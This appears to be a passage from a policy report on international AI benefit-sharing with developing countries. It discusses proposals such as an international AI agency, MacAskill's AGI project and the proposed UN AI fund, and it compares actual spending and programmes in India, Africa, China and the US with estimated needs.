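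In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, check that countries met them, and promote access to AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards by letting only countries the agency had found compliant import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Other countries could not easily avoid the restriction by stockpiling, because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. The agreement would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips, so it would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

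Belfield expects some governments to resent being told which technology they may own, as they have under the nuclear treaty. The complaint may be stronger for AI. Most nuclear power stations do not need highly enriched uranium, so a country can give it up and still have nuclear electricity. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own machines may need the same chips as a company training a dangerous model. A country that accepts limits on these chips therefore gives up more, and can reasonably ask for more in return.

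### Paying particular countries to hold back

A leading state could also make separate deals, an approach known as strategic benefit-sharing. The United States might give an ally monitored access to an unreleased model if the ally agreed to stop weaponised AI from spreading. It might offer a rival money and better cyber defences to end a risky project. Such deals could give the leading developer enough of a lead to slow down and test its models properly.

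Countries that give up more will want more in return. Money and monitored access leave the leading state in charge, while model weights or a veto over new releases would shift some of its power to the recipient. A rival with a serious AI programme might insist on weights or a veto, because payments could stop once it had dismantled the programme. A health ministry with no such programme might be content with last year's model, and the leading state would give up little by sharing it.

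Payments for restraint tend to go to countries that could otherwise develop frontier AI, which puts poor countries at a disadvantage. Malawi, for example, is not close to training a frontier model, so nobody needs to pay it not to. A richer country with plenty of chips could get a generous offer, and other governments might then start AI programmes in the hope of being paid to end them. The poorest countries can count on a share only if the deal covers every country that follows the rules, including those that were unlikely to break them.

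### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a deal of that kind in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. A group of governments would hire one or more companies to build AGI, under an organisation modelled on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments and large companies could join by buying shares. MacAskill calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

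Countries that stayed outside the project could still be "in good standing" if they refrained from attacking members and from training any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without permission. That threshold is about 50 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. In return, they would get cheap but restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and 10% of the project's equity, half of it split equally between countries and half by population.

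Suppose that 180 countries with a total of 7 billion people qualify, and that the project pays out its entire profit of $1 trillion a year. The reserved equity would then earn $100 billion a year. The table compares Tonga, with about 100,000 people, and India, with about 1.4 billion.

| | Tonga | India |
|---|---|---|
| From the half split by country | $278 million | $278 million |
| From the half split by population | $0.7 million | $10 billion |
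| Total per year | $279 million | $10.3 billion |
| Share of the project's equity | 0.028% | 1.03% |
| Amount per person | $2,785 | $7.34 |

Under the mixed rule, a country of *p* people receives *H* ÷ (*N* × *p*) + *H* ÷ *P* per person, where *H* is half the payment, *N* is the number of countries and *P* is their combined population. Splitting everything by population would give each person $14.29. Countries with fewer people than the average of about 39 million therefore do better under the mixed rule, and larger ones do worse. Most of the world's poor people live in larger countries, so a rule meant to be fair to governments gives them less than a split by population would.

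An Indian family of four would receive about $29 a year, roughly enough for one basic phone at the price the GSMA hopes for. If the Indian government pooled the money instead of paying it out to families, it would have more than twice the estimated cost of giving every health facility reliable power. The money might be slow to arrive, though. MacAskill wants the project to pay for much larger training runs than companies would attempt, and expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Early profits could easily go into those runs, while the limits on other countries would apply from the start.

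The terms differ in the kind of access they provide.

| Term | Effect on a country in good standing |
|---|---|
| Cheap, restricted API access | Formal access to some models, at a price that more people can pay |
| Right to trade in AI products | Formal access to markets |
| Promise to respect sovereignty | Security rather than access |
| Share of the equity | Money that could pay for complements, and so for substantive access |
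| No right to buy frontier chips | A new limit on formal access |

The last term comes from the draft treaty, which lists the right to buy chips such as Nvidia's H100 only as a benefit of membership. A Kenyan health organisation that wanted to run DeepSeek v3 on its own H200 chips might be unable to buy them unless Kenya became a member. The equity is the only term that could pay for a laboratory or a nurse. Without it, the deal would have the same weakness as Intelsat, which offered a service that many countries lacked the equipment to use.

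Countries in good standing would also have little say over whether they kept that standing. Revoking it would take two-thirds of the votes, which are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. The United States could not revoke a country's standing alone, but if all the founders agreed, their combined 67% would be just enough, and the rest of the world could not stop them.

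### Whether the offer is good enough

A promise of access is worth less to a country whose people cannot use it. Let *V* be what a country would gain each year if everyone there could make good use of the models on offer, *s* the share of that gain within reach given its complements, and *c* the chance that the provider keeps its promise. Let *B* be the yearly value of whatever the country gives up. The government should accept if

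*c* × *s* × *V* > *B*

Suppose that *V* is $10 billion and *B* is $2 billion. If the country can realize only 10% of the gain, even a promise that is sure to be kept is worth only $1 billion, and the government should refuse. If the deal also pays for enough phones, power and training to raise the share to 30%, it is worth $3 billion. But if the government thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other side will keep its promise, the value falls to $1.5 billion and the government should again refuse. A donor that offers only complements or only credible guarantees may therefore get nothing for its money.

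*V* includes only what the country could not get otherwise. A government that can already download a Chinese model a few months behind the frontier may not give up much for a restricted API. For Malawi, *B* is close to zero, so almost any offer would be enough. A weak offer is more likely to fail with countries such as India or Brazil, which have enough engineers to want an AI industry but also many people who could not yet use the models.

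### What can be shared safely

A more generous offer can be more dangerous. O'Keefe worries that a country might accept chips or model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them, and therefore wants benefits that empower the recipient but remain safe if it defects. This is difficult because most benefits that a recipient can rely on are ones the giver cannot take back.

| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Could it help to build dangerous AI? |
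|---|---|---|
| API access | Yes, at once | Only slightly, if the provider monitors it |
| Model weights | No | Yes |
| Advanced chips | Not easily | Yes |
| Cash | Only future payments | Yes, if it buys chips |
| Power for clinics, trained nurses | No | Hardly at all |

Complements such as electricity for clinics have two advantages. The recipient keeps them whatever happens, and they are of little use for training a frontier model. But because the recipient keeps them, the giver can't use them as leverage over a country that breaks its promise. Providing them in yearly instalments would partly solve this, since a country that broke its promise would lose the next instalment but keep what it had already received.

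Engineers may also be able to make chips safer to share. Belfield describes chips with a limit on how fast they can exchange data, which would make it hard to link enough of them to train a frontier model, but a hospital could still run a finished model on a few. Other chips would slow down or stop unless they regularly received a digital certificate from an outside body. This would deter defectors, but it would also give the issuer power over every hospital that depended on the chips. O'Keefe adds that nobody yet knows how well such controls would hold up if a determined government tried to remove them.

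### When sharing speeds up a race

Sharing could reduce competition, because a country that expects to receive some of the winner's gains even if it loses has less reason to rush out an unsafe model. But Dennis and colleagues report that in some of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's (2022) models of racing, certain kinds of sharing make competition worse. A country that is too far behind to bother racing may join in once shared technology gives it a chance of winning.

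A simple example, much cruder than their models, shows how both can be true. Suppose the lagging country gets *W* if it wins the race and *L* if someone else wins, and racing costs it *C*. If its chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* and staying out is worth *L*, so it races if *p*(*W* − *L*) exceeds *C*. In the table, *W* is 100 and *C* is 15.

| What the leader shares | *p* | *L* | *p*(*W* − *L*) | Does the other country race? |
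|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0 | 10 | No |
| Technology | 30% | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Technology and 60 of the gains | 30% | 60 | 12 | No |
| The same, but the country expects only half of the promised gains | 30% | 30 | 21 | Yes |

After sharing its technology, the leader has to promise the other country more than 50 to keep it out of the race, because that country would receive the money even if it raced and lost. If the leader pays only countries that stay out, racing is worth 30 − 15 = 15, so any credible promise above 15 is enough. This is a strong argument for conditions like MacAskill's "good standing", even though developing countries dislike them. But the leader has to be able to tell who is racing, and a secret training run could be hard to detect.

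The risk of fueling a race is a reason to be careful about sharing AI with the few countries that could plausibly reach the frontier. A speech model for Malawian clinics would not bring Malawi into the race. Sharing money or clinic equipment with a stronger country would also do little to raise its chance of winning, unless the aid freed up a large part of that country's own budget for AI.

### Dependence and control

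The provider of AI can break a deal too. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could put new limits on technology that other countries would otherwise have had, and then offer to lift them in exchange for concessions. A fair deal could also turn coercive later. Once a country's hospitals and tax offices relied on a foreign model, the provider's government could threaten to withdraw it during a trade dispute.

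The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, openly advises the US government to use chips as this sort of leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states", countries whose support both the US and China might hope to win. Officials in those countries would have good reason to check the terms of such deals carefully.

Advocates of technological self-determination conclude that substantive access requires some control over the technology. The possibility of losing access can reduce what people gain from it today. Suppose a hospital would spend $300,000 to connect an AI service to its records and train its staff, and would then save $100,000 a year. If there is a 10% chance at the end of each year that the service will stop for good, it will last 10 years on average and save $1 million. If the chance is 40%, it will last two and a half years on average and save $250,000, which is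 less than the hospital would spend. In that case the hospital should not connect the service, and its patients lose the benefit even if nobody ever cuts the service off.

The argument against seeking full control is that it costs far too much. Belfield expected the data centre for a frontier model in 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars. Even running an existing open-weight model locally can cost a health service far more than using an API. A poor country that spent its money on independence would have less for the nurses and power lines that let people benefit from AI. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends that the United States help other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. This advice serves American interests, but a country that mainly wants better clinics might still be wise to accept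 such an offer.

Interdependence protects a country only if the other side also has something to lose. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, so the United States has to consider how the Dutch might respond. Forethought includes the Netherlands among the founders for this reason. Malawi can't make a comparable threat, so it is likely to depend on a supplier that doesn't depend on it, unless it can negotiate as part of a larger group.

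But a backup can make the hospital's investment worthwhile without giving it full independence. Suppose the chance of losing the service is still 40% a year, but the hospital can prepare an open-weight model as a backup for $20,000. The backup is weaker and saves only $50,000 a year after running costs. If the hospital uses it for three years after losing the main service, it saves another $150,000 and gains $80,000 overall.

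Requiring notice before access is cut off would also help. A country leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain why. A similar rule for AI would give a hospital time to switch to its backup. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone without any such delay. The rule would need an exception for models that turned out to be dangerous, and a government that wanted to pressure another country would be tempted to claim it, so the agreement would have to name someone other than the provider's government to judge the claim.

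## Programmes under way and what they have delivered

Existing programmes mostly require less in return than those bargains would, and many have delivered far less than was announced. A government might announce $10 billion in the hope that investors will supply most of it, commit $1 billion from its own budget, and spend $100 million in the first two years, which is the only money that would have bought anything by then.

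### The UN's proposed fund

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called at a summit in New Delhi for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue (UN News, *Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all*, 2026).

The United Nations Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable power and connectivity, few experts and usually no national AI strategy, while tier 4 countries can train large models of their own. The report's proposed fund of $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. Each would get a minimum of skills, compute, data and models,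 and help writing a strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they shared $3 billion equally over four years, each would get about $8 million a year. That could pay for some language data, rented chips and trained officials, but it would be a small sum for a country that also has to repair its power grid.

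By late November 2026 the fund was still only a proposal. In July, shortly after the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for it, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reported that he was still calling for it before the General Assembly's meetings in September. In November he told an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that he had proposed one. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to raise the money. The second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, would be an obvious place to ask for it.

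The UN already has a smaller fund for digital work. Donors had committed $8.6 million to it between its launch in 2023 and March 2026, according to the Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The proposed fund would be about 350 times as large. The existing fund has helped set up the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI, and has produced guidance on public digital systems such as electronic identity and payments. Nine countries are using the guidance and 16 more have asked for help with it. None of this work supplies clinics with AI, though the guidance may help countries with badly designed identity systems.

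A UN-supported network for building AI skills has grown faster. It had 27 centres in five regions by November, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Governments nominate the centres, so a new member may be an existing institute with a new title. The number of people trained would measure progress better than the number of centres.

Raising $3 billion from voluntary gifts would be difficult. The UN report suggests that technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. The report cites a charge on airline tickets as an encouraging precedent. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year, and at that pace the AI fund would take about 23 years to reach $3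 billion.

Bonds could provide the money sooner. In a scheme for the vaccine alliance Gavi, governments make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds that provide cash immediately, and the pledged money repays the investors. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The UN report suggests using similar bonds for data centres, but they seem a poor match because AI chips may last only five years, and donors would still be paying for them long after they were obsolete. Long-term borrowing makes more sense for power lines.

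### The New Delhi Declaration

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a declaration at the end of the summit where Guterres spoke, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The number later rose to 91.

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, recognises that countries need robust digital infrastructure and affordable connections before they can deploy AI. On access to AI resources, the signatories "take note of" a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is about the weakest response available in diplomatic language. The declaration therefore does not remove any block on access, lower prices or pay for chips, which may be why both leading AI powers could accept it.

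The large sums at the summit were commercial investments. EnterpriseAM reported $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure in India, while Fortune's headline figure was $200 billion. Companies will build data centres where they expect to profit, and a country such as Malawi gains little from them unless it can afford to rent their computing capacity.

### India's subsidised chips

India's own compute programme is much further along. The government has budgeted more than ₹10,300 crore (about $1.1 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar) for its IndiaAI Mission. It originally planned to offer 10,000 AI chips, according to Business Standard. A minister told parliament that the total had reached 38,231 by March 2026, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

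Many users will pay more than the advertised price of ₹65 (about 72 cents) an hour. That price applies to some entry-level chips, according to the personal site veda.ng, which examined the government's price tables. The lowest bid for an Nvidia H100, a chip suited to training large models, was ₹153 ($1.70) an hour. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government covers 40% of the cost of most work and the full cost of work on approved foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. If the 40% subsidy applies to the ₹153 bid, the user pays about $1.02 an hour for an H100.

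People were using far fewer chips than the government advertised. Veda.ng cites an Economic Times report, based on a letter from IndiaAI to its cloud providers, with these figures:

| Stage | Chips | Share of those committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by cloud companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to a user | 12,638 | 38% |
| In use | 7,418 | 22% |

Most of the unused chips, about 20,500, had no assigned user, while another 5,200 were assigned but idle. Officials may have been slow to approve applications, or too few suitable teams may have applied. Some chips may also not have been ready, since providers had installed only about half of the approved chips by June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Buying more chips would not solve any of these possible problems, and each would need a different remedy.

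The low use has probably not cost the government much. It subsidises time on chips that cloud companies supply, so the companies bear most of the cost when chips sit idle. When about 34,000 chips had been allocated, the government had paid only ₹111.85 crore ($12 million) in subsidies. A poorer country that bought its own data centre would bear the cost of idle chips itself.

The 190 projects approved by March 2026 were fairly varied, with 78 belonging to government bodies and 46 to startups and small businesses. More than 500 teams applied to build foundation models, and the government chose 12 in the first two phases. India also runs AIKosh, a shared library that had 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads. Some of those downloads may have led to useful products,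 but the download count doesn't measure how many.

India has plenty of engineers, so providing cheap compute makes sense there. Cheap compute would be less help to the team in the earlier example that needed $116,000 to build a speech model for a small language. At $1.70 an hour instead of $3, the team would save $2,600 but still need $110,000 for recordings and engineers.

The scheme is also for Indian users, so it is domestic public provision rather than international benefit-sharing. At a conference in New Delhi in December 2026, Ross Matzkin-Bridger of the Nuclear Scaling Initiative suggested that India could host computing for other developing countries, so that they would not each need their own data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nuclear Power Key for Scaling AI Data Centres* (2026). With three-quarters of its committed chips idle, India could begin by offering some of them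 to its neighbours.

### Chinese and American offers

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Membership does not in itself provide chips or training. China's September 2024 plan for building AI capacity was more specific, promising ten training programmes and workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. If each took 40 people, the total would be 400, or about four per country across 100 countries. Four well-trained officials could save a small country a good deal of money on its next AI contract, but they would be too few to train its nurses.

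The most useful thing that poorer countries have received from China so far is probably its companies' open-weight models, which people can use without their government signing anything. Web traffic can understate the importance of these models. American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%, according to an analysis by the think tank RAND cited in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026). Those figures do not include, for example, a Kenyan startup that runs Qwen on its own machine, or the startup's customers.

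The American programme openly promotes exports. An executive order of July 2025 required the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on rivals' technology. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and help with feasibility studies.

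A complete package could remove more obstacles than a chatbot account, because a health ministry might get working software and someone to install it. But most of this help has to be repaid. Suppose a country borrows $100 million for ten years to buy a package. It would pay about $15.6 million a year at 9% interest, or $13.6 million if an American guarantee lowered the rate to 6%. The guarantee would save the country about $2 million a year, but the country would still repay about $136 million in total. Calling this a "$100 million AI programme" would greatly exaggerate what the United States had given.

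The packages must also comply with American export controls, so an order like the one of June 2026 could stop the service while a country was still repaying its loan. A careful finance minister would ask for repayments to stop in that case.

### Development banks

Development banks mostly lend, but according to the UN report, lending suits some countries better than others. In tier 0 and tier 1 countries, expected returns are often too low to attract private investors, so grants and domestic revenue have to pay for the first steps. Development loans become more practical once a country has data centres, startups and customers who can pay.

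The same reasoning applies to different kinds of complement. Banks find it easier to lend for electricity than for patient records, because a power company can repay a loan from its customers' bills, while better records may save lives without bringing the clinic any income. Under Mission 300, which began in 2024, the World Bank and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa to electricity by 2030. This electricity programme may do more for the use of AI there than many AI programmes.

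The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have also started the AI 10 Billion Initiative to speed up AI adoption across Africa, according to NextBillion's *The African Development Bank Group and the United Nations Development Programme* (2026). The name refers to the $10 billion they hope to attract from all sources, not money they have already set aside. A 2025 summit on AI in Africa resolved to establish a $60 billion fund. The UN report warned that several recent announcements of this sort did not clearly identify their funding sources. It added that even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still be left out.

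Private companies have built some of the infrastructure in the meantime. Cassava Technologies recently opened a site with 2,000 AI chips in Cape Town. ITWeb's *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* reports that Cassava executive Boyd Chislett said this was not enough, and that 40,000 chips would need over 100 megawatts of power. That much power could supply 20,000 clinics with 5 kilowatts each, although the two uses don't compete directly, because a clinic far from the grid needs a power line or solar panels more than another power station. At the same event, Marie-Antoinette Rose Quatre, who heads an African body that reviews governance, said that 57% of the continent's schools have no computers. Those schools have more urgent needs than a data centre in Cape Town.

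### Free subscriptions and supported clinics

Companies' free offers in India reach more people than any of these programmes could. In July 2025 the phone company Airtel offered its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid plan from Perplexity, an AI search company. That autumn, Google offered 18 free months of its AI Pro plan through another phone company, Jio, and OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan that normally costs ₹399 a month.

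All three offers deal with price, and they help most where price was the only barrier. Google's offer, for example, required an unlimited 5G plan, so everyone eligible already had a good phone and plenty of data. A farmer with a basic phone got nothing from it. The offers did give many students and small businesses a stronger tool than they would have paid for.

The number of people who accepted a free plan shows little about whether it was useful. Suppose 1,000 people take a free year, 300 are still using the paid features in the final month, and 50 then subscribe. The company has gained 50 customers, who at ₹399 a month would pay a total of about $2,700 a year. A development agency would want to know what happened to the other 250, who found the tool useful enough to keep using but could not or would not pay. OpenAI's first free years should have run out in November 2026, so the company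 will soon be able to count such users.

Those 250 would lose less than one might expect, because a student on ChatGPT's uncapped free plan could still ask as many questions as before, though of a weaker model. A free plan that continues indefinitely is also easier to plan around than Project SHARE's 16 months of satellite time. But people may still stop using it, as most of the Sierra Leonean teachers did while their chatbot was free.

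Horizon 1000, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation's programme for African clinics, has $50 million for 1,000 clinics, or $50,000 each. At list price, that sum would buy a year of ChatGPT Go for about 940 people. Clinics are much more expensive to reach because someone has to fit the software to their records, train the staff and fix what breaks. The 1,000 clinics are a target for 2028, so the figure does not show what the programme has achieved so far.

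The end of a programme like this matters more than the end of a subscription. Nakul Jain, who runs the company APLYD, told the December conference that several public-sector AI projects had struggled to get beyond a pilot once their first government money or grant ran out. If each of the 1,000 clinics needed $5,000 a year for technical support after 2028, someone would have to find $5 million a year. Rwanda's health ministry would be wise to settle who will pay for its share before the clinics rely on the software.

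### How the sums compare

The next table shows the programmes' funding alongside estimates of need. The amounts are not directly comparable, because a grant is worth far more to a country than a loan or investment of the same size.

| Programme or need | Main obstacle | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund | Institutions | $8.6 million | Donors' commitments by March 2026 |
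| India's compute subsidies | Compute | $12 million | Paid out in the early phase |
| Horizon 1000 | Skills and institutions | $50 million | Committed money, technology and support |
| IndiaAI Mission | Compute and skills | $1.1 billion | Government budget |
| Proposed UN fund | Compute and skills | $3 billion | Target, with no fund yet |
| *Reliable power for every health facility* | *Electricity* | *$4.9 billion* | *Estimated need* |
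| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Skills and compute | $10 billion | Hoped-for total |
| African AI fund | Compute and skills | $60 billion | Announced total |
| AI infrastructure in India | Compute | $250 billion | Investors' pledges |
| *Broadband in sub-Saharan Africa* | *Connection* | *$418 billion* | *Estimated need* |

The three smallest figures are the closest to actual spending. The UN's $3 billion would cover about 60% of the cost of powering health facilities, or less than 1% of the cost of African broadband. By comparison, AI attracted $258.7 billion of venture capital in 2025 (Gulf News, *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*, 2026), or $3 billion about every four days.

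The table omits formal permission because none of these programmes does much about it. No sponsor has promised to keep a service running if the US government restricts it.

Compute is the obstacle cited most often, although the UN's scientific panel on AI judged in a November 2026 brief that data has the highest reuse value but currently attracts the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel also said that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented chips and good local data. According to the summary in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the brief warns that access to AI does not by itself ensure benefit, and that expertise and effective institutions matter too. Yet the Bridgetown summit, held a day after the brief was published, proposed shared regional pools of chips, according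 to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### Market-building and the sponsors' replies

Many people in the countries meant to benefit doubt the sponsors' motives. For the July dialogue in Geneva, two coalitions of civil society groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America issued a joint statement against "AI extractivism". They argued that poorer countries supply the labour, minerals, energy and water behind AI but have little power to shape it or gain from it. They want richer countries to accept larger obligations, as in climate agreements, and to support a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use.

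The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that countries could become dependent on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own data. It supports the UN fund and open-source AI, and draws almost the same distinction as this report, saying that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion".

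Some of the South Centre's remedies could conflict with one another. It wants governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource. This would help a country bargain with a company that wants its hospital records, but it could also slow work on neglected languages. People speak Ikposo in both Togo and Ghana, so a team building a speech model might need permission from both governments before it could share an hour of recordings.

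*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports that DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said at the UN in September that developing countries cannot be reduced to "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. Most Congolese would still benefit from becoming users. A government can reasonably want both a say in how AI is designed and tools that work in its clinics next year, but the two aims compete for the same budget.

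Sponsors reply that delay also does harm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Badr Jafar, an Emirati envoy for business and philanthropy, argues that donors should pay for what others will not, such as local-language data and the people who keep a system working after the pilot ends. Jafar's argument answers the criticism better, because the data and trained staff remain useful if the country later changes supplier.

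Building a market can also benefit the people in it. Airtel's customers got a year of Perplexity's paid service free, Perplexity hoped to keep some of them, and anyone who disliked the service could leave. The objection to market-building is much stronger when a ministry takes a ten-year loan for one company's chips, models and records system, because leaving would mean replacing all of them while still repaying the loan.

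Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" for a foreign company's models. She said that the power to cut them off had to be a condition of buying them. A hospital could use that power only if it kept its own records in a form that other software could read and had staff who knew how to work without the system. Both would cost money, and a buyer could ask the sponsor to include them in the price.
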